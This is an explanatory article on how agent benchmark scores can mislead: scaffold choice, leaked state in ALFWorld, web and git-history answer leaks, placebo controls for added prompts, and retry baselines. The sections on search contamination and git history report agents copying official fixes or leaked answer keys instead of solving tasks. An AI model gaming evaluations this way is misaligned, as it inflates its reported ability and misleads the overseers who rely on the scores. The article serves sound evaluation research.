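METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It normally uses two scaffolds of its own. One is a simple ReAct loop. The other, Triframe, has the model propose several actions at each step, rate them and carry out the best. Because companies have put so much effort into their commercial coding scaffolds, readers often ask whether these would give much longer horizons.

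METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no clear improvement from using Claude Code instead of ReAct, or Codex instead of Triframe. When METR resampled its results many times, Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer time horizon with Claude Code in 50.7% of the samples, close to the 50% expected if the two scaffolds were equally good. GPT-5 had a longer horizon with Codex in only 14.5%, so Codex may have been worse. Earlier trials with other models hadn't shown major gains either.

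METR checked several ways the test could have been unfair to the commercial scaffolds. It rescored the correct answers that its scoring code had rejected because of extra spaces or line breaks. It also gave Claude Code four times as many tokens, which barely changed the result. It did not test the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI trained for use with Codex, and it describes its adaptation of both scaffolds as rough.

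Scaffolds may still matter despite the null result. METR compared good scaffolds with each other, and early measurements suggested that Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe, so each model already had the more suitable of METR's two. The tasks may also have put the commercial scaffolds at a disadvantage, because developers usually work alongside Claude Code and Codex, while METR's agents work alone. GPT-5 with Codex often ended a run by offering further help, although there was no user to reply.

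### One scaffold for everyone, or the best for each?

These results bear on a dispute about how to compare models. One side wants evaluators to give every model the same scaffold, or at least to disclose which one they used. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* does the former, testing every model with Terminus-2, which offers a command line and no special tools. The argument for a common scaffold is that if one company tunes its scaffold for months and another doesn't, their published scores partly reflect that difference in effort. Using the same scaffold removes this advantage, and using a simple one makes the test easy for others to repeat.

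The other side objects that a weak common scaffold understates what models can do. Starace cites a forecast by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with little effort to draw out its ability and 62.2% with much more. The lower figure would falsely reassure someone assessing whether a model could carry out a dangerous task. It is also of limited use to a company buying a coding assistant, because the vendor's scaffold comes with the model. Developers can now automate the search for better scaffolds, so the gap between a plain scaffold and the best available one may grow.

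A common scaffold can also favor some models over others. When Zhu and colleagues moved existing benchmarks onto the single scaffold of *UniACE*, GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 36.7% to 63.3% on a set of database tasks, while DeepSeek-V3.2 lost between 11 and 36 points on the three domains of τ²-bench. Judging by their logs, GPT-3.5 Turbo had been failing to follow the old scaffold's text format and did better with structured tool calls. Standard scaffolds also change over time. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports a significant upgrade to its scaffold in February 2026, so a newer model's higher score there could partly reflect the upgrade unless Epoch also reran the older models.

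If each model is tested with its best scaffold, someone has to decide when to stop searching for a better one. According to Starace, METR's researchers spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in their main time-horizon paper and did less tuning for the others. That is reasonable if the aim is to find out what those two models can do, but it makes them harder to compare with the rest. A fair comparison of best performances would need a similar amount of tuning for every model, and few evaluators report how much they did.

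The position paper's alternative to a fixed scaffold is to test every model with every scaffold. This gives the most information because it shows directly whether one model stays ahead of another when the scaffold changes. Some evidence suggests that rankings are more stable than scores. Starace cites a study by Ndzomga of 33 scaffolds on eight benchmarks, in which absolute scores became harder to predict when the scaffold changed but the ranking remained stable. A common scaffold is therefore easier to defend for ranking models than for measuring how capable each one is.

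Grids require many runs, however. *Harness-Bench* needed 20,454 to try each combination once, and repeating them to separate fit from luck would multiply that number. A smaller design runs every model twice, once with a simple common scaffold and once with the scaffold its developer recommends, under the same limits on time and tokens. The first score is useful for comparing models and the second for choosing a product. If two models swap ranks between the first score and the second, their order depends on the scaffold.

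## Do the interface and the tools give the answer away?

A scaffold can leave every decision to the model and still make those decisions easy, because the scaffold also controls what the model sees. If the prompt already contains the information the agent is supposed to find, a high score is weak evidence that the agent can find information. A search tool that leads to a page of benchmark answers causes the same problem.

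### A household game that a script can finish

ALFWorld is a set of text games about household chores, and many researchers use it to test methods of training agents. In one game, the agent has to clean a bowl and put it in a cabinet. It moves between cabinets, drawers and tables, gets a short description of what is in each, and chooses its next action. Trained agents now complete about 90% of the games, and the agents' developers usually take this to mean that the agents act on what they observe.

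Chen and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents*, tested that assumption with Patrol, a script that contains no language model. Patrol uses a table of how often each kind of object lay in each kind of place in the training games. It visits the most likely places first, opens any that are closed, and checks only whether the target object is there. Once it finds the object, it follows a fixed recipe for that type of task. In the bowl game, it checks cabinets 6, 5 and 4, finds the bowl in the third, and finishes in ten steps.

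Patrol solves all 134 unseen games, which are set in rooms that don't appear in training, and 138 of the 140 games in familiar rooms. ALFWorld's hand-coded expert, which can look up the game's hidden state, solves 90.3% of the unseen games and 83.6% of those in familiar rooms.

Patrol is a more elaborate baseline than a no-op agent. Someone had to write its recipes, and it benefits from objects lying in similar places from room to room. Its perfect score means that an agent could reach a 90% success rate by following a similar routine, though it doesn't show that trained agents do so. Similarly, the script that nearly matched leading models on ComtradeBench showed that a high score there required few decisions from the model.

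### One fact, two sources

At every step, most trained agents receive both a description of the scene and a list of the actions the game accepts. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) uses a typical prompt, which includes both and instructs the model to pick an action from the list. When the agent is at cabinet 4, the list includes "take bowl 1 from cabinet 4" only if the bowl is there, so the list reveals the one fact that Patrol needs. A second version of Patrol, which reads the list and ignores the descriptions, also solves all 134 unseen games.

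Researchers noticed something similar before language model agents existed. According to Chen and Chen, Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht (2021) gave a text-game agent hashed observations, replacing the text with meaningless codes. The agent also received the valid actions, and it played as well with the codes as with the text. The same text always produces the same code, so an agent can still recognise a repeated situation. The agent therefore didn't need to understand the descriptions, but it may still have used them to recognise situations.

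The visual version of ALFWorld has a similar side channel. *GTR-Turbo* (2025) notes that the environment supplies a text description along with each image, so an agent that is supposed to use vision may rely on the text instead.

### Changing one source at a time

Chen and Chen's set of tests, LOOKOUT, alters the games to find out what an agent uses. The strongest agent they tested is Qwen2.5-7B, trained on ALFWorld with a reinforcement learning method called GiGPO. Its results on the unseen games were:

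| Change to the game | What it isolates | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 91.8% |
| Every observation emptied, true action list kept | Whether the list is enough | 74.6% |
| Decoy list, with actions for taking the target at every stop | Whether the observations are enough | 83.6% |
| Empty observations and decoy list together | What the agent can do without either source | 23.9% |
| 30% of accepted manipulations silently leave everything unchanged | Whether the agent checks what its actions did | 87.3% |
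| True hint about where the object is | How many failures come from the search | 99.3% |
| False hint | Whether the agent recovers from wrong information | 64.9% |

The observations and the list supply the same fact, so the agent can still get it when only one of them is changed. The separate results are therefore misleading, because they suggest that the agent hardly needs either source. It solves 74.6% of the games with empty observations and 83.6% with the decoy list, which are drops of 17.2 and 8.2 points. If the drops simply added up, the agent would still solve about 66% of the games with both changes. It actually solves 23.9%, not much more than the 18.7% that the list-reading Patrol gets with the decoy list.

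To find out which source the agent uses when it has both, Chen and Chen edited single steps taken from the expert's games. For example, they took a moment when the agent is at a cabinet without a bowl and added a bowl to the observation, to the action list or to both. The correct next action is now to take the bowl. They measured the response as

$$R = \sigma\,[\pi(A \mid x') - \pi(A \mid x)]$$

where $\pi(A \mid x)$ is the probability that the agent chooses action $A$ given the original prompt $x$, and $x'$ is the edited prompt. The sign $\sigma$ is $+1$ if the edit should make $A$ more likely and $-1$ if it should make $A$ less likely. An agent that follows the edit completely gets 1, and an agent that ignores it gets 0.

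The 7B agent scored 0.50 when only the observation changed, 0.25 when only the list changed and 0.69 when both did. A 1.5B model trained with the same method instead scored higher when only the list changed (0.44) than when only the observation did (0.24). Their ordinary success rates, 91.8% and 79.1%, don't show this difference.

The success rate alone doesn't show whether an agent notices silent failures. Patrol drops from 100% to 33.6% when manipulations can fail, because it never checks whether they worked. Adding one rule, to repeat any action that gets the reply "Nothing happens.", brings it back to 100%. The 7B agent loses only 4.5 points, but it repeats the failed action in just 13 of 403 cases. It usually discovers the problem later, when its next manipulation is impossible, and needs 7.4 extra steps per game.

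When given a false hint, the agent went to the named place first in every unseen game. That is a sensible way to use a hint, and an agent that searched well would lose only a few steps before looking elsewhere, but this agent's score fell by 26.9 points. It scored 99.3% with a true hint, which suggests that most of its ordinary failures also come from the search.

Chen and Chen caution that decoy lists and failing actions never occur in training, so an agent may do badly because they are unfamiliar. They propose training a control agent on altered games to test whether unfamiliarity explains the results. This problem affects low scores more than high ones. Solving 74.6% of games with empty observations is good evidence that the list is usually enough, despite the strange prompt, but the 23.9% score could partly reflect confusion. The study also covers only six models, with one run per game,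 and agents trained without an action list may behave differently.

Deleting the list altogether makes every agent score zero. The list also supplies the exact names that the game accepts, and without it the 7B agent writes "coffee table 1" where the game expects "coffeetable 1". *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) instead replaces the list with templates such as "take (object) from (receptacle)", which show the format without revealing what is in the room.

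An agent can reasonably rely on a list of valid actions if the product it's meant for provides one. A household robot wouldn't get such a list, so success that depends on one is poor evidence of how well an agent would control a robot.

### Searching the web for the answer key

An agent with web search can find the benchmark it is being tested on. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) logged every source that three of Perplexity's search agents retrieved while answering Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 expert-written questions. For about 3.4% of the questions, the agents retrieved a copy of the exam, answers included, from Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. In one log, an agent worked out its own answer, then replaced it with the one in the dataset.

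The agents did better on these questions than on the rest, but these questions may have been easier. Han and colleagues therefore reran them with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by about 15%. Because the leak affected so few questions, it raised scores on the whole exam by half a point at most.

They also tried broader restrictions. Without any search, the score of Sonar Deep Research, one of the three agents, fell to about a third. That drop is much larger than the effect of leaked answers alone, because the agent also lost all its legitimate sources. Limiting the search to pages older than the benchmark lowered scores by less, which suggests that some newer pages helped but doesn't show whether they contained leaked answers. The filter also relies on page dates, which are sometimes missing.

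Leaks are more common on older exam questions, which study websites copy. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on six medical benchmarks. On MedMCQA, which uses questions from Indian medical entrance exams, the agent Tongyi DeepResearch retrieved nearly a quarter of the questions together with their answers. It got about 95% of those right, compared with 87% overall.

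Wang and colleagues conclude that leaks inflate scores by up to 4%. That figure comes from 149 HLE questions. It seems to be the difference between the score on all of them (24.8%) and the score on those for which no benchmark-related link turned up (20.8%). The agent retrieved an explicit answer for only three of the 149, which could add at most 2 points. The rest of the gap may reflect differences between the two sets of questions.

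A high leak rate may inflate the score only slightly. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so the leaks are unlikely to have added more than 2 points. Restricting the search tool prevents leaks on some benchmarks but not others. Valyu's agent, which appears to search curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, had no leaks on MedQA but a 78% leak rate on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles.

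### Fixes in a project's history

Each task in SWE-bench and its successors is based on a bug that developers have already fixed, and comes with a copy of the project from before the fix. Projects store their versions with a program called git, and if the benchmark's makers don't remove the versions made after that copy, an agent can display the official fix with one command.

*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* measured this leak in the public containers of SWE-bench Pro. It ran 17 models five times each on the 731 tasks, in the original containers and in cleaned ones without the later history. Both sets had the same project files, and the agents had no internet access, so the difference in results isolates the effect of the history.

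| Model | Public containers | Later history removed | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder Next | 57.8% | 43.4% | 14.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.5% | 50.6% | 6.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.7% | 50.0% | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 56.6% | 3.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.6% | 53.7% | 0.9 |

The other twelve models changed by less than two points. Opus 4.6 scored almost three points higher than the older Opus 4.5 in the public containers but three points lower in the cleaned ones. Qwen3-Coder Next's score in the cleaned containers is close to the 44.3% that its developer reports.

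The size of the leak depends on how often an agent looks at the history, and a prompt can change that. When the researchers told Qwen3.6 27B to consult the history before every edit, its score in the public containers rose from 51.4% to 66.8%. Part of that gain could be legitimate, because older versions of the code can also help explain a bug. A run with the same instruction in the cleaned containers would have separated the legitimate gain from the leak.

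*Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) found the same leak in a set of 300 tasks in several programming languages. The code that built the containers had removed later history from the Python projects but not from the others. None of eight models scored higher after the cleanup, and Claude Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 points.

Removing the history doesn't help if the agent can find the fix online. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes tests at Cursor, a company that sells a coding assistant and trains its own models. An auditing model examined 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. In 57% of them, the agent had found the fix on the public web, and in 9% it had taken the fix from the project's history. When Cursor blocked both sources, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

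The auditor classed 63% of Opus 4.8's successful runs as retrieving the fix, or about 55 of its 87 points. But closing the routes lowered its score by only 14 points, so it could apparently solve most of those tasks without looking up the answer. The share of runs that copy a fix therefore greatly overstates the inflation here, as Gemini's leak rate did on MedQA. The 14-point drop may also slightly overstate it, because the agent lost access to online documentation as well.

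Jain reports a loss of under one point for Opus 4.6, compared with 6.9 in *Dissecting model behavior*. The scaffolds may explain the difference, since the one in *Dissecting model behavior* encourages Claude models to make 50 or more tool calls, which gives them more chances to come across the history. Jain also notes that the size of the gap depends on the prompt.

Older models rarely looked up fixes. In 2025, Hamin and Edelman searched the logs of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) for *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*. On 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks, OpenAI's o3 used a newer version of the code for two successful solutions, and none of the other four models did so. The search may have missed cases, and Cursor tested models on different tasks, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

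### Closing the routes

*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes web search and git history as two routes to the same fix, so closing only one is not enough. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) closes both for its SWE-bench Pro scores by hiding the history until grading starts and blocking GitHub's addresses, but it warns that stronger models may find other ways to get the fix. Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified without network access and deletes all history after the original bug report.

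If only the later history is deleted, the agent can still study how the code developed, as a human programmer would. CAIS and Cursor instead give the agent a project with a single version, which is safer but removes legitimate information. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) uses a harsher rule for agents whose tools it can't restrict. It marks a successful run as failed if the log contains "git log" or "git show", even if the agent would have solved the task anyway. The score can therefore understate the agent's ability.

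Switching benchmarks doesn't necessarily remove the routes to the answer. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* recommends reporting SWE-bench Pro instead, but that benchmark's public containers leaked. According to *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by the AI company Poolside, the company noticed the leak because its model's score jumped on SWE-bench Pro but not on other benchmarks. After removing the history, Poolside reviewed the logs and found other ways of cheating.

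### Leaked answer or memory?

A model may also know the answer from training. CAISI treats this as a separate problem from looking the answer up, since an agent can look up answers even to a benchmark that appeared after its model was trained. The remedies also differ, because removing the history from a container doesn't stop a model from using a fix it remembers. Endor Labs, a security company, audited coding agents on security tasks in *Recall not reasoning* and found that recall from training was the most common form of cheating it could confirm.

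Running the agent without tools is a simple way to start separating the two. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) did this with BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions meant to require long web searches. Without any tools, MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of them correctly in at least one of four attempts. Since it couldn't search, it may have memorised the benchmark, or it may have known enough about the subject to work out or guess the answers. The same two explanations could account for Gemini's 97% on MedQA without search.

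Search can also lower a model's score, so the no-tool score isn't a fixed amount that search adds to. In another test, the researchers left the search tool working but removed every document that supported the right answer. All six models did worse than with no search, and MiniMax M2.5 fell to 8.0%. The remaining documents had apparently led them away from answers they could have given from memory.

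New questions remove more of the uncertainty. *LiveBrowseComp* contains 335 of them, each dependent on a fact published in the 90 days before the benchmark was built. Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With search, scores were 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp. People needed a similar amount of effort for both benchmarks, so harder questions probably don't explain the drop. But new questions rule out both remembered facts and answer keys already on the web, so the drop can't show how much each contributed to the old scores. To separate the two, evaluators would have to rerun the old questions with the leaking pages blocked, as Han and colleagues did with Hugging Face.

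## Do added prompts, skills and memories help because of what they say?

Developers give agents extra information in skills, in memories of earlier tasks or of the user, and in instruction files that tell a coding agent how a software project works. Such an addition also lengthens the prompt, introduces new headings and examples, moves the task description, and may change how many steps the agent takes. Any of these changes could raise the score, but developers usually credit the advice. Expert hints in the prompts of automated search systems raise the same problem.

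A memory's position in the prompt can affect whether it helps. In *What Is This Memory Useful For?*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) asked a model questions with and without a memory of an earlier web page visit, and recorded whether the memory helped, hurt or made no difference. Moving the memory elsewhere in the prompt, without changing its wording, changed 10% of these results.

### Four versions of the prompt

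To separate these influences, an evaluator can run the same tasks with four versions of the prompt: one with nothing added, one with the real text, one with a placebo and one with swapped text. The placebo is irrelevant text that should match the real text in length, format and position. The swapped text is a real skill or memory from another task. For an instruction file, it could be the file from a different repository.

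| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Real text against nothing | The whole effect of the addition, which is what users experience |
| Placebo against nothing | The effect of extra text of that length, format and position |
| Swapped text against placebo | The effect of advice about this general kind of work |
| Real text against swapped text | The effect of information about this particular task |

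With $S$ for the score, the last three differences add up to the first:

$$S_{\text{real}} - S_{\text{none}} = (S_{\text{placebo}} - S_{\text{none}}) + (S_{\text{swap}} - S_{\text{placebo}}) + (S_{\text{real}} - S_{\text{swap}})$$

This sum holds for any four scores. The table's descriptions of its parts are correct only if the placebo's sole effect is to fill space, and some placebos have other effects.

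Evaluators can't match the number of steps across versions in advance, because the agent decides when to stop, but they can report it for each version. In *VibeMemBench*, notes from earlier tasks shortened glm-5's average run from 77.1 steps to 66.2, and the benchmark's placebo, the passage about sunny weather and dumplings, shortened it to 69.3. For deepseek-v4-pro, the passage reduced the average by 3.2 steps and the notes by 2.7. Only kimi-k2.7-code took fewer steps with the notes but not with the passage. So for two of the three models, most or all of the reduction may have nothing to do with what the notes say.

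### Generated skills that did no better than office supplies

In *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?*, Huang (2026) had a coding agent write one skill for each of four kinds of work: cleaning data, querying databases, running statistical tests and producing reports. Nine model configurations attempted each of 56 tasks three times, and Huang used the majority result for each task. The models answered in a single reply without tools, so the experiment tests the text of the skills, not an agent's ability to load and apply them.

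The placebo was a skill about setting up office supplies, with the same layout as the real skills and a length within 1% of theirs. The pass rate was 68.3% with nothing added, 67.5% with the real skills and 66.9% with the placebo.

| Comparison | Difference in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Real skill against nothing | −0.8 | −3.8 to +2.0 |
| Real skill against office supplies | +0.6 | −2.2 to +3.4 |
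| Office supplies against nothing | −1.4 | −3.4 to +0.6 |

These results are compatible with either a 2.2-point loss or a 3.4-point gain from the skills' content, so they don't prove that the content has no effect. A developer might well want a three-point gain. But the results make a ten-point gain on these tasks very unlikely.

The choice of tasks also limits what the experiment could find. Without a skill, the models passed 28 tasks more than 80% of the time and 11 tasks less than 30% of the time, which left little room for a skill to help on those tasks. On the other 17, the real skills lowered the pass rate by 2.6 points, with an interval from −11.1 to +5.2. Huang also had no expert-written skill as a positive control to check that the experiment could detect a good skill, as a reference solution checks a grader.

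Evidence from another benchmark suggests that good skills can help a lot. According to Huang, SkillsBench found that human-written skills raised scores on 86 tasks by 16.2 points, while generated skills brought no overall gain. The generated skills are a rough control, since they also add a skill file to the prompt. They are a weaker control than a placebo because the two kinds of skill may differ in length and layout, and bad advice in a generated skill could cancel out a benefit from the added text.

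A placebo can also test explanations for a drop in performance. Huang's real skills did worst on data cleaning, where the pass rate fell from 57.1% to 50.8%. Huang suggests that general advice in the skill sometimes overrode the task's own instructions. In one case, the model followed the skill's advice to fill in missing ages by copying a neighbouring value, although the task said to use the median. The office-supply placebo gives no advice about missing values, yet the pass rate still fell to 52.4% with it. Across 126 combinations of task and model, there were 8 fewer passes with the real skill and 6 fewer with the placebo, so conflicting advice seems to explain only a small part of the drop. Telling the models that the task takes priority over the skill raised the pass rate by less than one point, which is consistent with this explanation.

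### Notes that the agent depends on

Content clearly matters when the agent can't get the information anywhere else. Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agent Memory Post-training*, trained a small Qwen model to keep notes in files during long tasks in shopping, bug fixing, web research and machine learning. When the conversation grows too long, the software replaces it, and the agent has to continue from its notes. Luo and colleagues copied each run at the first replacement and continued it in three ways: with the agent's own notes, with blank notes, and with notes of matched length from another task of the same kind.

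Average success fell by 14.1 points with blank notes and by 11.5 points with swapped ones. The swapped notes have the same length and format as the agent's own, so the 11.5-point loss must come from their content. The remaining 2.6 points could come from general advice useful for any task of that kind, or from chance. Blank notes reduced success most in shopping, by 29.4 points. There the software clears the conversation between purchases, so the agent has the customer's earlier requirements only if it wrote them down.

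An agent that reads swapped notes could buy the wrong things because it is following another customer's requirements, so the 11.5 points combine the loss of the right information with any harm from the wrong information. A fourth copy of each run, with notes unrelated to any of the tasks, would help separate the two.

Yang and colleagues controlled for length in a different way, by keeping the memory the same and changing the question. Memories helped more on questions whose answer they contained than on similar questions whose answer they didn't. The difference was 0.33 (95% interval 0.21 to 0.46), on a scale where a correct answer is worth 1. They had used the answer key to find the matching questions, which could have biased the choice, so they repeated the test with pairs picked by a model that saw the question and the memory but not the answer. Adding the memory raised accuracy from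 15.6% to 50.0% on 32 such pairs, while accuracy on 42 control pairs went from 14.3% to 11.9%.

The same experiment shows why it isn't enough to count only the answers that a memory corrects. When Yang and colleagues paired memories with random questions, adding the memory corrected 11.8% of the answers that had been wrong and spoiled 14.5% of those that had been right. Even memories that didn't contain the answer corrected 10.1% of the wrong answers, so some of these changes may have come from adding text, whatever it said.

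These results are for recalling facts in a single reply. In the same study, memories had no measurable effect on software engineering or scientific programming tasks. *VibeMemBench*, which also uses programming tasks, provides weak evidence that content matters. Real notes raised the share of solved tasks by 1.1 to 4.5 percentage points for four of five models and left the fifth unchanged, but every interval included zero. The irrelevant passage, given to three of the models, brought no gain. Those three solved 3 to 5 percentage points more tasks with the real notes than with the passage, though the difference in length could explain part of that gap. The benchmark includes only tasks on which notes had already helped another model, which favours the real notes.

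### Deleting or storing text

Deletions need a control too, because they also shorten the prompt. Some memory systems in *VibeMemBench* retrieved long transcripts full of instructions from old tasks, and the agents often did worse with them than with no memory. In 62 of these cases, *VibeMemBench* deleted the lines that looked like instructions, and the agents succeeded in an average of 0.60 more of the four runs per case. Deleting the same number of other lines at random instead raised the average by 0.48.

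The instructions therefore seem to have caused little of the harm. The makers blame the amount of text, which is plausible, but they had chosen these cases because the agents did badly in them, so some of the improvement may have come from bad luck not repeating. Rerunning the cases with the full transcripts would show how much.

Comparisons between two kinds of memory have a similar problem. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) tested three models on three benchmarks. Agents that retrieved records of past runs averaged 53.5%. Agents that retrieved rules inferred from those runs averaged 49.0%, and did worse in seven of the nine combinations of model and benchmark. Wang and colleagues argue that agents store mistaken rules and then act on them. But rules are also more compact than records and formatted differently, so the difference in scores alone doesn't show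 that mistakes in the rules caused it.

A closer comparison used two versions of an agent. Both could write guidance for the current task, but one then discarded it and the other stored it for later tasks. Storing it lowered success in all four settings, by 3.3 to 28.0 points. This is good evidence that storing the guidance did harm in these set-ups. Replacing the stored guidance with irrelevant text of the same length would test whether its content caused the harm.

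### Placebos that change behaviour

Liu (2026), in *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?*, studied agents that lose the early part of their conversation while planning a project. A short digest reminds the agent of facts such as which task depends on which. As a placebo, Liu kept the digest's format and length but replaced these facts with invented ones about tasks and resources that don't exist in the project.

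With the real digest, DeepSeek made 20.4 calls per run to look up information. With the invented facts it made 31.9, which is 18% more than with no digest. The share of tasks it completed didn't change by more than chance would explain, so an evaluator who looked only at completion would have missed the effect. The agent may have made the extra calls to check facts that didn't fit the project. The extra calls disappeared when Liu shortened the digest from about 209 tokens to about 77. GPT-5.5 made no more calls with the invented facts than with no digest.

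Liu also filled the digest with real facts picked at random. These reduced calls by about 22%, the same as facts picked with hindsight about what an agent would later look up. Random selection is therefore a useful extra baseline for any memory system meant to choose its memories well. If random selection does as well as the system's own method, that method isn't helping, though the stored content may be.

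Off-topic text can also lower accuracy. In *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (Farmanfarmaian, 2026), a small Qwen model reads four attempted solutions to a competition mathematics problem before giving its own answer. When these were replaced with solutions to other problems, matched in length, accuracy was 16.4 points lower than when the model read no solutions (95% interval 9.1 to 24.1). The model often copied what it read, and 104 of its 192 wrong answers matched an answer in the off-topic solutions.

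Other apparent placebo effects may be chance. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) tested whether a memory about the user changes which news sources six models cite on the 2026 US midterm elections. A memory that the user likes a certain publisher made the models 33 to 39 points more likely to cite it among their first three sources. The placebo, a memory that the user keeps a houseplant on their desk, had no detectable effect on any of five measures when averaged over the models.

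Two of the six models seemed to react to the houseplant. Claude Opus 5.5 cited more right-leaning sources, a shift about as large as the average effect of telling the models that the user is a Republican. Claude Fable 5.1 became 20 points more likely to cite a particular right-leaning publisher. Each result would look significant on its own, but with five measures per model there were 30 comparisons, and chance alone should produce one or two results like these.

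### Why one baseline isn't enough

Because a placebo can change behaviour, the value of a text can look quite different depending on the baseline:

| Experiment | Nothing added | Placebo | Real text |
|---|---|---|---|
| *VibeMemBench*, deepseek-v4-pro, tasks solved | 67.1% | 63.7% | 67.1% |
| Liu, DeepSeek, look-up calls per run | about 27 | 31.9 | 20.4 |
| Liu, GPT-5.5, look-up calls per run | 29.6 | 27.4 | 20.1 |

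The notes in *VibeMemBench* seem to add 3.4 points for deepseek-v4-pro when compared only with the placebo, but the model solves just as many tasks with no notes. In Liu's experiment, the placebo comparison also overstates how much the digest helps DeepSeek, saving 11.5 calls compared with the placebo but fewer than 7 compared with adding nothing. It understates the benefit for GPT-5.5, which saves 7.3 calls compared with the placebo and 9.5 compared with adding nothing.

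The placebo comparison is most misleading in the mathematics experiment. When the model read four wrong attempts at the right problem, it scored about 12 points lower than when it read nothing. It scored 4.5 points higher than when it read the placebo, off-topic solutions, but that difference is within the range of chance. An evaluator with only the placebo as a baseline would conclude that reading wrong attempts is harmless or even slightly useful.

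A baseline with nothing added shows whether the addition is worth having, but a gain over it could come from the text's length or format rather than its content. Evaluators therefore need this baseline to decide whether to add the text, and the other to find out whether its content is why it helps.

A placebo that closely resembles the real addition matches its format better, but the agent is more likely to act on it, as DeepSeek may have done with the invented project facts. A passage about the weather is easier to ignore but looks nothing like a set of coding notes. Huang's office-supply skill falls between these extremes, because it has the layout of a real skill but gives instructions that no data-science task needs. But it covers only one topic, and another might distract the models more or less. Running two very different placebos would show how much the result depends on which placebo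 is used.

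## Does an elaborate method beat simply sampling more?

Besides adding text to a prompt, developers may have an agent debug its own code, evolve programs over many generations or debate with copies of itself. These procedures all call the model many times, and extra attempts alone can raise a score. To find out what a procedure contributes, an evaluator can compare it with a random-sample baseline, which uses the same budget for independent attempts by the same model.

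### What extra attempts add

Suppose a model solves a task with probability $p$ on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. It fails one attempt with probability $1-p$ and all $k$ attempts with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds, called pass@k, is therefore

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p = 0.3$ and $k = 5$, this is $1 - 0.7^5$, so five attempts raise the success rate from 30% to 83% with no change in the model.

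The formula applies to one task at a time. A model that always solves 30% of a benchmark's tasks and never solves the rest also averages 30%, but extra attempts don't raise its score. Evaluators therefore calculate pass@k for each task and average the results.

Since $p$ is unknown, they have to estimate it from samples. The standard method comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). Draw $n$ samples, where $n$ is at least $k$, and count the $c$ that pass. Then work out how often a random choice of $k$ of them would contain only failures:

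$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

If 3 of 10 samples pass, 21 of the 252 ways to choose five samples contain only failures, so the standard estimate of pass@5 is 92%. Putting the measured pass rate of 0.3 into the simpler formula, $1-(1-p)^k$, gives 83%. Estimates made that way are too low on average because the formula allows the same failed sample to count twice. For example, if the true pass rate is 0.3, the true value of pass@2 is 51%. With just two samples, the standard estimate is 100% when at least one passes and 0% otherwise, so it averages 51%. The simpler formula gives 75% when one sample passes and 100% when both do, so it averages about 41%.

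### Choosing one of the samples

Suppose a user has five candidate patches, each with an independent 30% chance of working. The user still has to choose one, and picking at random succeeds 30% of the time, the same as making one attempt. An evaluator who picks with the benchmark's hidden grader can report an 83% success rate, but a user wouldn't have that grader.

Some ways of choosing among samples don't leak the answer. If a programming task comes with public example tests, the evaluator can choose a sample that passes them. For short answers, the evaluator can take the most common one, but this works only if the right answer is more common than any wrong one. On a yes-or-no question where each sample is right with probability $p = 0.3$, the majority of five samples is right 16% of the time.

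Some problems have a grader that anyone can run. In one circle-packing problem, for example, the aim is to fit 26 circles into a square without overlap and make the sum of their radii as large as possible. A short program can check any proposed packing, so a mathematician can legitimately generate thousands and keep the best. Much of the research on automated program search uses problems like this.

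### Retrying on HumanEval

In 2024, few developers of agents compared them with plain retrying. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, did so on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. They reran three elaborate agents: LDB debugs code that fails, Reflexion has the model reflect on its mistakes before trying again, and LATS explores alternative solutions. They also wrote three simple baselines:

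- Retry runs the model up to five times, until the code passes the example tests in the problem description.
- Warming does the same but raises the temperature, a setting that makes the model's output more random, from 0 to 0.5.
- Escalation starts with a cheap model and moves to more expensive ones when the code fails.

Warming was about as accurate as the best elaborate agent, with no significant difference. Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more than warming, and LATS cost over 50 times more. Escalation was more accurate than a version of LDB that used GPT-3.5 and cost less than half as much.

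All of these agents used the example tests, so none had an unfair advantage in choosing its answer. Retrying did as well as reflection and debugging on HumanEval, so the agents' scores there were no evidence that these techniques help. They may still help on harder tasks, such as those in SWE-bench.

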